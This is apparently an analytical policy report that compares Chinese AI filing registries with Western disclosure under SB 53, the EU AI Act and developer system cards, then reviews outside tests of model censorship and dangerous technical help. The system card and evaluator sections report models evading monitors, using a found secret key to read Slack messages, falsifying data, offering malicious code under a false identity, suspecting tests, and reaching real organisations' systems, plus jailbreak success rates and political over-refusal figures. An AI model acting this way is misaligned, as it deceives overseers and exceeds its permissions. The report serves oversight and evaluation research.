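| FTC inquiry | An order, usually with fines only for breaking it | No known penalty |
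| RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and withdrawal of a model | No known fine |
| Restructuring promises | Court action by California or Delaware | No known action |

### Does enforcement reward vague policies?

A law that makes companies keep their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. If xAI had only promised to take honesty seriously, instead of setting its 50% limit on lying, a prosecutor would have found it almost impossible to prove that the company had broken its promise.

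The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all recently weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, according to KQED. Anthropic dropped its promise less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

But the timing doesn't show that SB 53 was the cause. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason, and OpenAI had already made its framework more flexible in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. OpenAI also included its risk tiers in a document it published to comply with SB 53, which is the opposite of what the worry predicts. A researcher could test the idea better by counting the checkable promises in each framework before and after January 2026, then comparing companies covered by the law with smaller ones that aren't.

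The small penalties also weaken the incentive to write a vague policy. A company has little reason to rewrite its policy to avoid losing 13 minutes of revenue, although its lawyers may worry more about bad publicity and other lawsuits that quote the policy. If legislators raised the fines without changing anything else, breaking a promise would become more expensive, but companies would also have more reason to keep their promises vague.

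SB 53 requires a developer's policy to cover internal use and the security of its model weights, and to describe its thresholds. I don't think this does enough to prevent vagueness, because the developer only has to describe its approach and can choose both the threshold and the test. It could say that it will add safeguards when its experts believe a model "significantly" increases a danger, and it would be hard to prove in court that the experts were wrong. A Chinese provider can't do the same with the 90% pass mark for its model's answers, because it didn't write that rule alone and can't lower it.

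Legislators could require each threshold to name a test and the result that would trigger safeguards. Tests go out of date quickly, so developers would need permission to replace them, perhaps after a notice period. Legislators could also add a basic duty to take reasonable care, a version of which the EU already has, so that a company couldn't escape responsibility by promising very little. SB 53 already requires California to review the law every year, which gives legislators a regular chance to make these changes.

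## What can outsiders see of a Chinese filing?

The most revealing documents about a Chinese service go to the regulator, and the public sees only a one-line entry in a list. In California, by contrast, a prosecutor can start with a safety framework that anyone can download.

### What the provider submits and what the public gets

Pi and colleagues describe the paperwork in their comparison of the Chinese and British registers. The table shows this paperwork alongside what the CAC publishes about a filed generative AI service.

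| Subject | The provider submits | The public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Business licence, identity documents of the people responsible, a signed letter of commitment | Name and region |
| Product | Functions and how users reach them, monthly active users, protections for minors | Name, and sometimes the type of device |
| Training data | Sources and labelling rules | Nothing |
| Safety tests | Self-assessment report and test questions | Nothing |
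| Filters | List of blocked keywords | Nothing |
| Result | | Filing number and date |

The older algorithm registry, which also covers recommendation systems, is slightly more informative. Its entries give the algorithm's category and main purpose, in plain language that the company supplies. The CAC releases these entries in batches as Word documents and has no page for searching or filtering them, so anyone who wants an overview has to download and combine the files.

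Providers also have to report some problems after launch. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a lawyers' review of the year, describes an emergency guide that TC260 issued in September 2025. The guide tells providers to inform the authorities immediately about serious incidents, such as a large data leak or a grave breach of socialist core values, if five occur within 24 hours, more than 10,000 users are affected, or the incident could harm society. Outsiders could learn a lot from these reports about how filed services behave, but the reports go to the authorities.

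### Two registries that are easy to confuse

The algorithm registry is older and much bigger than the list of filed generative AI services, which had 1,245 filings at the end of October 2026. The registry's first thirty public entries appeared in August 2022 and included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022).

In the best study of the algorithm registry, Pi and colleagues read 17 Chinese rules, templates and manuals and nine British documents, then analysed the public entries. By November 2025 the Chinese registry contained 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other organisations. About three quarters of these organisations had a single entry, while Tencent had 33 and ByteDance 23. Nearly 88% of entries concerned generative AI.

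Pi and colleagues worked mainly from published material, so they can explain how the registry is supposed to work but not how officials check a submission. They saw only successful entries and didn't try to judge whether the registry makes AI safer. They also use the word *bei'an* for both registries, so a reader could mistake 5,822 for the number of chatbots that officials have tested. The list of generative AI services had only 611 filings and 306 registrations on 1 November 2025, according to Bird & Bird.

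Neither figure is a count of models. Bit Wise found that Baidu's Ernie model has two entries in the algorithm registry, one for the consumer app and website and one for products sold to businesses. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that the totals on the newer list don't equal the number of models or companies.

They don't show how many services are still running, either. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* gives a total of 796 filings at the end of February 2026. The CAC's next four regular notices added 72, 120, 124 and 133, which brings the total to exactly 1,245. So either nobody cancelled a filing in those eight months, or the CAC still counts services that have closed. The second is more likely, since AI products are launched and shut down quickly.

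The lists are more useful for studying the industry than for judging one product. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab analysed more than 6,000 records from both registries in *China's AI Landscape*. She found that private companies dominate both the development and the use of models, and that filings of new models surged about six months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The timing fits reports that companies rushed to compete with R1 and then waited for officials to review their models.

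### What the lists reveal about DeepSeek

DeepSeek has two entries in the algorithm registry. The first appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before R1 made the company famous. DeepSeek's models share one entry on the list of generative AI services, because developers file a model family and later versions usually aren't listed separately. An outsider can therefore confirm that DeepSeek filed, roughly when it first filed, and which company is responsible.

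An outsider can also infer that DeepSeek probably reported that its model had reached the 90% pass mark for answers, but the entry doesn't show whether the score was 91% or 99%, which subjects the failed answers concerned, or how many attempts DeepSeek needed. The Hangzhou company whose model failed its first official test would get the same kind of entry, once it passed, as a company that passed on its first attempt. If officials approved DeepSeek's service on condition that it block a certain subject, the list wouldn't show that either.

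The biggest gap in what outsiders can see is whether officials test later versions of a model. R1 didn't exist when DeepSeek's first entry appeared in 2024, so officials can't have tested it by then. They may have tested it afterwards, since Bit Wise heard that the CAC stays in contact with providers after launch. But nothing in the public record confirms that they did, and the national standard doesn't require them to.

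Published changes are rare. In its notice for September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported a change to the filing information of one service, out of more than 1,100 on the list. Chinese developers release new versions far more often, so most updates evidently do not appear in the public filing record. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot alone released about ten new versions in 2025, according to Qian's incomplete list.

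Changes to where a company offers its service are easier to see. The CAC listed Apple Intelligence under the name of a Shanghai subsidiary, according to Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reports that Shanghai's regulator later announced the service's extension to tablets and laptops. Readers learned that Apple could offer the service on more devices, but not whether officials had tested it again.

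### Why a missing name proves little

A service may be missing from the list because its maker never applied, because officials are still reviewing it or have rejected it, or because it doesn't need a filing.

In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr estimated that the country had 305 models, of which about 45% had completed filing. The others had not necessarily failed. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305, and Bit Wise suggests that they may never have planned to put them online. The filing system also excludes military research, services offered only abroad and models that a company uses only internally.

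Companies also normally have to wait for a review, which Qian estimates usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model. Apple waited much longer. It began submitting parts of its AI platform in early 2025, and China suspended the review that June, according to *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*, an article on the Russian trade site Sostav that draws partly on Reuters. If this is right, Apple was missing from the list both while officials were reviewing its application and after they had stopped, so nobody could have told from the list which was happening.

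The difference between a pending application and a rejected one is also unclear. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail and could keep resubmitting its model for a long time without ever receiving a final refusal.

An outsider can narrow down the possibilities by looking at the product. A chatbot open to the public in mainland China is unlikely to be exempt from filing. Users can check the model number it must display against the lists, and a missing number may mean that the provider skipped the filing. Outsiders can't make these checks before a product launches.

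### Other places to look

Provincial lists are often more up to date than the national one. In November 2026, Shanghai announced five registrations on the 9th, then Shanghai announced six filings and Guangdong three on the 11th, according to headlines alongside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The CAC did not publish its notice for September and October until the 20th.

These lists also allow a rough check of the national figures. In January 2026 Beijing reported more than 200 filed models, about 30% of the country's total, and 147 registered applications (Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026)). That fits the national total of 748 filings at the end of 2025 fairly well. In English reports, however, "registration" can mean either procedure. The total in TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211*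 (2026), for example, can't be compared directly with Beijing's figure for filed models.

Penalty notices show some of what goes wrong after launch. In its November 2025 notice about missing AI labels, the CAC said that some apps left the visible label out of files that users exported, and others left the provider's name or code out of the metadata. In June 2025 Shanghai's regulator summoned the makers of Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with virtual characters, because the characters had produced vulgar content, according to Mondaq. Outsiders can learn from such notices that a named product had a particular fault, but a service without a penalty isn't necessarily safe, because officials may never have looked at it.

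Users can run a small test of the regulator by reporting a chatbot for a dangerous answer and asking it the same question a month later. If the answer is still dangerous, they can't tell whether officials dismissed the complaint or haven't read it. If the answer has improved, the company may have fixed the problem without hearing from officials.

Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about their legal risks, so a prospectus may explain which products have completed filing and whether the company has received penalties. The company has good reason to be accurate, because investors could sue over a false statement. But a prospectus mainly covers risks to the business, so it is unlikely to include the test questions or the officials' comments on them.

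Developers can also publish their own safety results. These may cover dangers that the filing tests leave out, but the developers choose which tests to run and whether to report them. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested for such dangers but kept the tests private.

### How good are the reasons for secrecy?

The confidentiality rule in Article 19 of the Interim Measures covers commercial and state secrets. Protecting commercial secrets is reasonable because a competitor could save a lot of work by copying a company's data sources or its rules for labelling data.

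Some of the documents would also be less useful if they were public. Users could look for ways around a published keyword list, and developers could train their models on the officials' questions. Publishing the keyword lists would also be politically awkward, because together they would show which subjects worry the authorities most.

These reasons apply much less to the result than to the contents of the file. Knowing that 94% of a model's answers were acceptable wouldn't let anyone rebuild it, and knowing that the company needed three attempts wouldn't let anyone evade its filter. The CAC could also publish which version officials tested and when they last retested it.

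The best argument against publishing scores is that they might mislead people. Each provider writes its own questions, so a company that scored 98% on easy questions could look safer than one that scored 92% on hard ones. The CAC could avoid this by publishing the results of its own tests, provided officials give every model questions of similar difficulty. Or it could publish only whether a service passed on the first attempt.

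In Britain's register of government algorithms, by contrast, public bodies publish how a tool works, its data and its risks, and use the exemptions in freedom of information law to decide what to leave out. Around eighty records were online by 2025. The register shows that an authority can protect sensitive details without hiding nearly everything, but it covers public services, so it doesn't prove that private companies could safely disclose as much.

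The British register has a different weakness, because nobody checks its entries. In 2022 two English police forces published a record of a tool for predicting domestic abuse. They described its data sources, listed 46 risk factors, and promised to add an impact assessment before using the tool. In 2025 the record still had no assessment, and Pi and colleagues had to learn from other sources that the project was on hold. In China, officials would probably have demanded the assessment, but the public might never have known it was missing.

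Article 19 protects secrets that officials and assessors learn in their work, so it doesn't appear to stop a Chinese company from publishing its own score. But companies have little reason to publish one. Customers can already tell from the filing number that the service passed, and announcing a score of 93% would only raise questions about the other 7%.

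## What can outsiders see of a Western developer's compliance?

Western developers publish much of what a Chinese company sends only to the regulator, including test scores, descriptions of safeguards and some of their failures. A system card can be as long as a book. But outsiders can verify a score only if they can repeat the test or someone independent of the developer has run a similar one.

### Sorting the claims about GPT-6 Astra

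Outsiders can repeat some of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Named external evaluators ran others, and readers have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the rest.

HealthBench, a public test of how well and how safely a chatbot answers health questions, belongs to the first group. A researcher with access to Astra can ask it the same questions and compare the scores. Readers can also check some of OpenAI's arithmetic without running the test. On the version for clinicians, Astra scored 68.2 with answers averaging 3,185 characters. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, so Astra lost about 3.5 points, which gives the published score of 64.7. On 22 September, almost three weeks after the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had configured the original tests wrongly. Anyone who had repeated the tests by then could have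 found the error.

Some public tests are much harder to repeat. OpenAI used four public benchmarks to measure Astra's hacking skills, which bear on its Critical rating for cybersecurity. But Astra's standard safeguards prevent most outsiders from checking how dangerous the model is. With those safeguards, it completes only 2.4% of tasks that involve writing a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% when OpenAI loosens them for approved security professionals.

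Outsiders can compare OpenAI's claims about Astra's hacking ability with results from Irregular, a security company that ran its own tests. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. This supports OpenAI's claim that Astra is a big step up, but gives less support to the Critical rating, because Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts did see such attacks, on a browser and an operating system. OpenAI has told the makers of the software but is withholding the product names because some systems may still be vulnerable, so the public can't check these attacks until it names them.

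SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, provides a closer check. It measured Astra's accuracy at 57.8% on difficult virology questions, excluding those the model refused to answer. OpenAI reports 55.8% on what appears to be the same test, but counts refusals as wrong. If OpenAI also excluded refusals, its result would be about 60%, so the two organisations roughly agree.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check its simulation of Astra at work. The company took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past conversations and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them, while another AI model imitated the software tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. In one case, Astra found a secret key and used it to read Slack messages without permission.

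The tasks, the simulator and the monitor all belong to OpenAI. The company also judged misbehaviour by reading the models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). It reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's, so some of the improvement could come from misbehaviour going undetected.

Other claims depend on OpenAI's word even though outsiders did the work. Four private organisations tried to get past Astra's safeguards, and OpenAI says none found a method that met its criteria for a serious failure. But it doesn't name the four, so readers can't ask them. The chapter on safeguards is a summary of a confidential internal report, which OpenAI's leaders used when deciding that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

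### What a careful reader can find

Model cards differ a lot in how much readers can check. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi compares Anthropic's 150-page card for that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. He complains that Google often mentioned a test without giving the result, and that Anthropic sometimes did the same.

A detailed system card at least lets critics challenge the developer's conclusions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, praises Anthropic's card as thorough and honest about its limits, but argues that some of its verdicts are too confident. For example, the AI models that graded Opus 4.8 came largely from the same family, so they may agree because they share its assumptions. The card alone was enough to raise this objection, but finding out whether the verdicts were wrong would require much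 more access.

Readers can also compare system cards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, called the risk from misaligned behaviour "low". In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said the company had assessed Fable 5's risk as "very low". The first rating may have covered both models and the second only Fable 5. Without a definition of either term, readers can't tell whether Anthropic changed its mind.

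Developers also edit cards after publishing them. OpenAI's change log for Astra's card shows that on 9 September the company added warnings about the limits of its alignment tests and removed a chart. Some outsiders track such edits independently. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) covers an update to the card for an older model, GPT-5.5, in which OpenAI only replaced two links with a new one. A tracker that catches a change this small would probably also catch the removal of a safety result.

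### What external evaluators receive

OpenAI describes the access it gave evaluators in some detail.

| Evaluator of Astra | What it received | What it could not see or test |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The model and its raw reasoning, for a limited time | How well monitors catch Astra when it carries out longer tasks |
| Apollo Research | A near-final version for three days, with visible reasoning for two of them | The reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for one comparison |
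| SecureBio | Several versions, including one that doesn't refuse biological questions | Whether Astra's best plan for evading DNA screening would work in practice |
| Four unnamed organisations | A test version that showed which safeguard had blocked a request | Not disclosed |

Apollo, which specialises in testing for deception, had only three days, which is very little time. It found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at the highest setting, about half of Astra's samples included a remark that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way, and OpenAI published that conclusion.

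In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that this problem limits what publication can achieve. A court can order a company to disclose a simple algorithm it hides as a trade secret, and experts can then examine it. But if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even full access to its weights may not settle how it behaves elsewhere. Rost offers this as a hypothesis, based on ratings he made alone. Apollo's results suggest that access still helps, because its testers noticed Astra's suspicion by reading the model's reasoning.

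The UK AI Security Institute built a test after models had attacked real open-source projects. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise, for instance by offering malicious code to a simulated software project under a false identity. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more clearly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. The institute couldn't tell how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was fake had influenced its behavior.

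The institute can publish under its own name. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes its methods for testing whether a model will sabotage safety research and applies them to four models. On 28 September the institute also reported a comparison that isn't in Astra's card. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI had presented Astra as the better-behaved model. Astra may simply have been better at finishing attacks, but someone who read only the card wouldn't have known about the difference.

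METR has published critical findings too, including some from its pilot review of OpenAI's internal system, though it had not verified the fixes. In other cases, the public sees only the developer's summary of METR's view. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic writes that METR's testing was "consistent with" Anthropic's own conclusion that the model remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research. That could mean METR reached the same conclusion, or only that it found nothing to contradict it.

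Payments to evaluators are harder to trace than their access to models. British taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute, and METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. OpenAI doesn't disclose in Astra's card whether it paid Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular, or whether they needed its approval to publish. An evaluator that depends on a developer for fees, or just for access to the next model, has a reason to soften its criticism.

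Evaluators can also cause problems. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real organisations' systems. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left test systems connected to the internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. In Astra's card, OpenAI writes that Irregular "reported" testing Astra without public internet access, so readers have to trust OpenAI's account of what Irregular told it.

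### Can outsiders tell whether a promise was kept?

Even an accurate system card can't show compliance if the developer's framework is too vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the non-profit SaferAI, scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and decides who is responsible. It gives quotations from the framework and reasoning for each score, so a company can point to exactly what it thinks is wrong.

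Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 companies would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot using practices that other companies already follow.

None of the 12 companies scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that such language makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its commitments. They think the frameworks are more useful for companies' own planning than for outsiders trying to hold companies to account.

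The study's criteria are demanding. They come from a risk management framework that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Siméon Campos helped write both the framework and the study. Someone who thinks AI is too new a field for such standards could reasonably give higher marks. The study also scores companies on what they promised, so a careless company with a good document would outscore a careful one with a thin document. Several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have since changed their policies, so the scores may be out of date. These limits matter less for the finding about vague wording, because anyone can read the sentences in question.

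OpenAI made a promise of this kind in Astra's card. After reporting that Astra's reasoning had become less informative, OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are well behaved. It didn't state the limit, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether a later model has crossed it.

### Reports that only the authorities see

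Some Western safety reports are as confidential as a Chinese filing. Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law exempts these summaries and reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests. From 2027, the office must publish an annual report on incidents, but it can include only anonymous, combined information.

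Developers may also redact parts of the frameworks and model reports they publish, for example to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, so readers can at least see that something is missing. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Those that signed the code of practice also send the office their safety framework and a safety report on each of their most capable models. The public gets a summary of the training data and sometimes a shortened safety report.

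Some of this secrecy is justified, but it means the public must trust officials to read the reports properly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose evidence and empowering the government to verify it. The report also says that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

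Few people can do this work, and they change jobs. One of the report's contributors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

### Whistleblowers and leaks

Employees can see what a company leaves out of its reports. For example, the public learned of the two OpenAI employees' warning about monitoring from the New York Times. System cards and incident reports wouldn't normally mention an ignored email like theirs.

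SB 53 gives special protection to those employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

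The protection has gaps. An engineer whose job doesn't involve safety incidents has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report a suspected violation of the law. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists among the people an employee may tell. By contrast, the EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, can protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act or when the danger is imminent.

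Contracts can also silence people. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

Leaks are also difficult to verify. A journalist may have seen the leaked emails, but readers usually haven't, and an employee who lost an argument may leave out the other side's reasons. Leaks are most useful when officials learn from them which documents to demand.

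### Is self-reporting just publicity?

OpenAI's system card for Astra includes findings that make the company look bad, which is evidence that system cards are more than advertising. One of the worst, reported on the card's first pages, is that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to. OpenAI also admitted that Astra's perfect score on one hacking benchmark was probably inflated, because the model had memorized an old vulnerability. It retired a biology test after finding that a variable's name gave away part of the answer.

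Anthropic's three incidents are a stronger case. They were found among more than 140,000 test runs that no outsider could search, though the affected organisations might eventually have noticed. Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it knew that customers and regulators would soon be asking. A company under such pressure may still report honestly.

A developer's self-reports can also be used against it. In court against OpenAI, Bonta is now citing the company's own count of the times it lost control of its agents.

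However, a developer decides how to interpret its own bad results. After reporting its finding about monitoring, OpenAI said that Astra respects restrictions better than its predecessor, which made the company confident enough to release the model. That judgement rests partly on the internal simulation, which nobody else can repeat. The developer also chooses which tests to mention. Because OpenAI had promised to assign risk tiers, outsiders noticed that they were missing from three releases. But only its own staff would know if it had run an extra test, disliked the result and never mentioned the test.

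## What can be checked by testing the models themselves?

Outsiders can run their own tests, even though they can't make a developer reveal tests it has kept private. They can question a public chatbot without permission, and they can download many Chinese models and run them on their own computers.

### Downloaded weights and hosted services

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test a version that doesn't change. Two researchers can confirm that they have identical files, ask the model the same questions months apart and expect nearly the same results. They can also see how the model behaves without the filters a company adds to its own service. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have published the weights of leading models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on their own servers.

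A company that runs a hosted service can replace the model, rewrite its hidden instructions or tighten a filter at any time without telling anyone. An outsider who repeats the same questions every week will notice when the answers change, but won't know what the company altered. Once the company retires the old version, nobody can repeat the original test.

Testers have to choose settings even when a model's weights are fixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department testing body, explains its choices in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It ran the downloaded model on its own servers, in a compressed version that Z.ai also seems to use for its customers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its setup worked. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards. Chinese officials assess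 services, so a downloaded model isn't exactly what they approved.

### Refusals on political questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on human rights reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that the government had censored. They put each question to most of the models 100 times, through programming interfaces.

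When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some of the Chinese models' answers were also badly wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

Pan and Xu chose mostly sensitive subjects, so DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate doesn't apply to political questions in general. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. This suggests the Chinese models weren't simply less capable or more cautious about everything.

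Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) controlled for caution more directly in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. For example, Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for Chinese cities. The table shows how often the models explicitly refused in English.

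| Developers | Request about China | Request about a foreign democracy | Request about an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (four models) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American (four models) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise supporters, compared with 23.6% of requests to express support.

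Counting refusals misses other kinds of restriction. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers, compared with 2% in English, avoided the request without openly refusing it, for instance by sending the user to official channels.

In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) tested newer models for Vals AI, a company that publishes AI benchmarks. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. In one exception, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and described the evidence. Chinese models generally favoured Beijing less in English than in Chinese, and less when Ozerov told them they were working for a US company.

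A model's score for political censorship depends heavily on the language, the setting and what the researcher counts. In a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when tested in Chinese but only 7% in English.

### Filters or weights?

The restrictions could be in the model itself or in the software around it, and at least some of DeepSeek's are in the model. R1dacted found censorship in DeepSeek-R1 when researchers ran the weights locally, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* draws the same conclusion from CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's weights.

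Hosted services can add further restrictions. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history. Their main experiment didn't measure this because it used programming interfaces, which don't show everything that happens in a consumer app. Western services have filters too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that safety filters made Google's Gemini, when used through its user interface, refuse more questions about political figures than other models did.

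Measuring how much a filter adds requires testing the developer's hosted service and the weights with the same questions and settings. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) came close by comparing Moonshot's own service, with its filter on, to the official weights on another company's servers. But the model reasoned before answering only on Moonshot's service, so we can't attribute a difference in results to the filter alone.

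### What the answers suggest about the Chinese assessment

Because the national standard tests the model's unfiltered answers, we would expect political restrictions to remain when outsiders download the weights, and they do in DeepSeek-R1. This is some of the best outside evidence that the Chinese assessment affects what companies build, although R1 was released under the standard's 2024 predecessor.

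Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM from before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the later Chinese models. This too suggests that the rules led to more refusals, but it is only one model, and its academic origins may also explain its openness.

Training data could produce some of the same results. Chinese censors have been deleting political material for decades, so a model trained on the Chinese internet will have little of it in its training data, whatever the CAC requires. American models don't go through a Chinese assessment before release in the West, yet the four that Liu and colleagues tested also refused more often when a request concerned China. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of censorship bias in every model tested.

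Pan and Xu argue that training data can't explain the whole gap, because switching from Chinese to English changed a model's refusal rate much less than switching from a Chinese developer to an American one. Later results from Ozerov and CAISI show that language has a stronger effect on whether models repeat official positions. Training data could explain this, but so could a company preparing its models mainly for officials who ask questions in Chinese.

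Companies may also restrict more than officials require. The standard's list of risks doesn't obviously cover a peaceful petition in support of the government, but a nervous developer might worry about social stability. Outsiders can't tell whether an official told a company to block requests for help with such a petition or the company chose to do so as a precaution.

Tests of models built on Chinese ones are even weaker evidence. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers struggled to remove official Chinese framing from the models they built on. But Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that when the American company CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, the new model described the detention of Uyghurs that DeepSeek had denied. CTGT sells customised models, so it benefits if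 customers stop worrying about inherited censorship.

### Dangerous technical help

Chinese models refuse dangerous technical requests much less consistently. CAISI has published several evaluations, beginning with one of three DeepSeek models in September 2025 (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). In July 2026, it and the UK AI Security Institute assessed the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

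| Model | What the testers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Openly malicious requests, with a common method of getting around safeguards | Answered 94%, compared with 8% for American models |
| GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most |
| GLM-5.2 | 10 tasks that involved developing software exploits | Refused none |
| GLM-5.2 | Sensitive biology questions | Answered far more than American models, but fewer than other Chinese models |
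| Kimi K3 | Exploit development and an attack on a simulated company network | Safeguards didn't prevent the attempts |

These results are roughly what we would expect under an assessment that tests political content thoroughly but has no test for weapons or hacking. But GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, so Z.ai apparently added safeguards that the standard doesn't test for. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models behave differently under the same Chinese rules, so much of that behavior must depend on each developer's choices, skill and budget.

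The comparison with American models is also flawed. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with their public filters on, but tested GLM-5.2 without any filter Z.ai may use on its own service. This is a fair way to assess the risk from criminals, who can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards, but a poor way to judge what a user in China could get from the filed service. The biology test also measured how readily a model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

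Weak safeguards do less harm when the model is less capable. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models, with their outer safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5. Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders.

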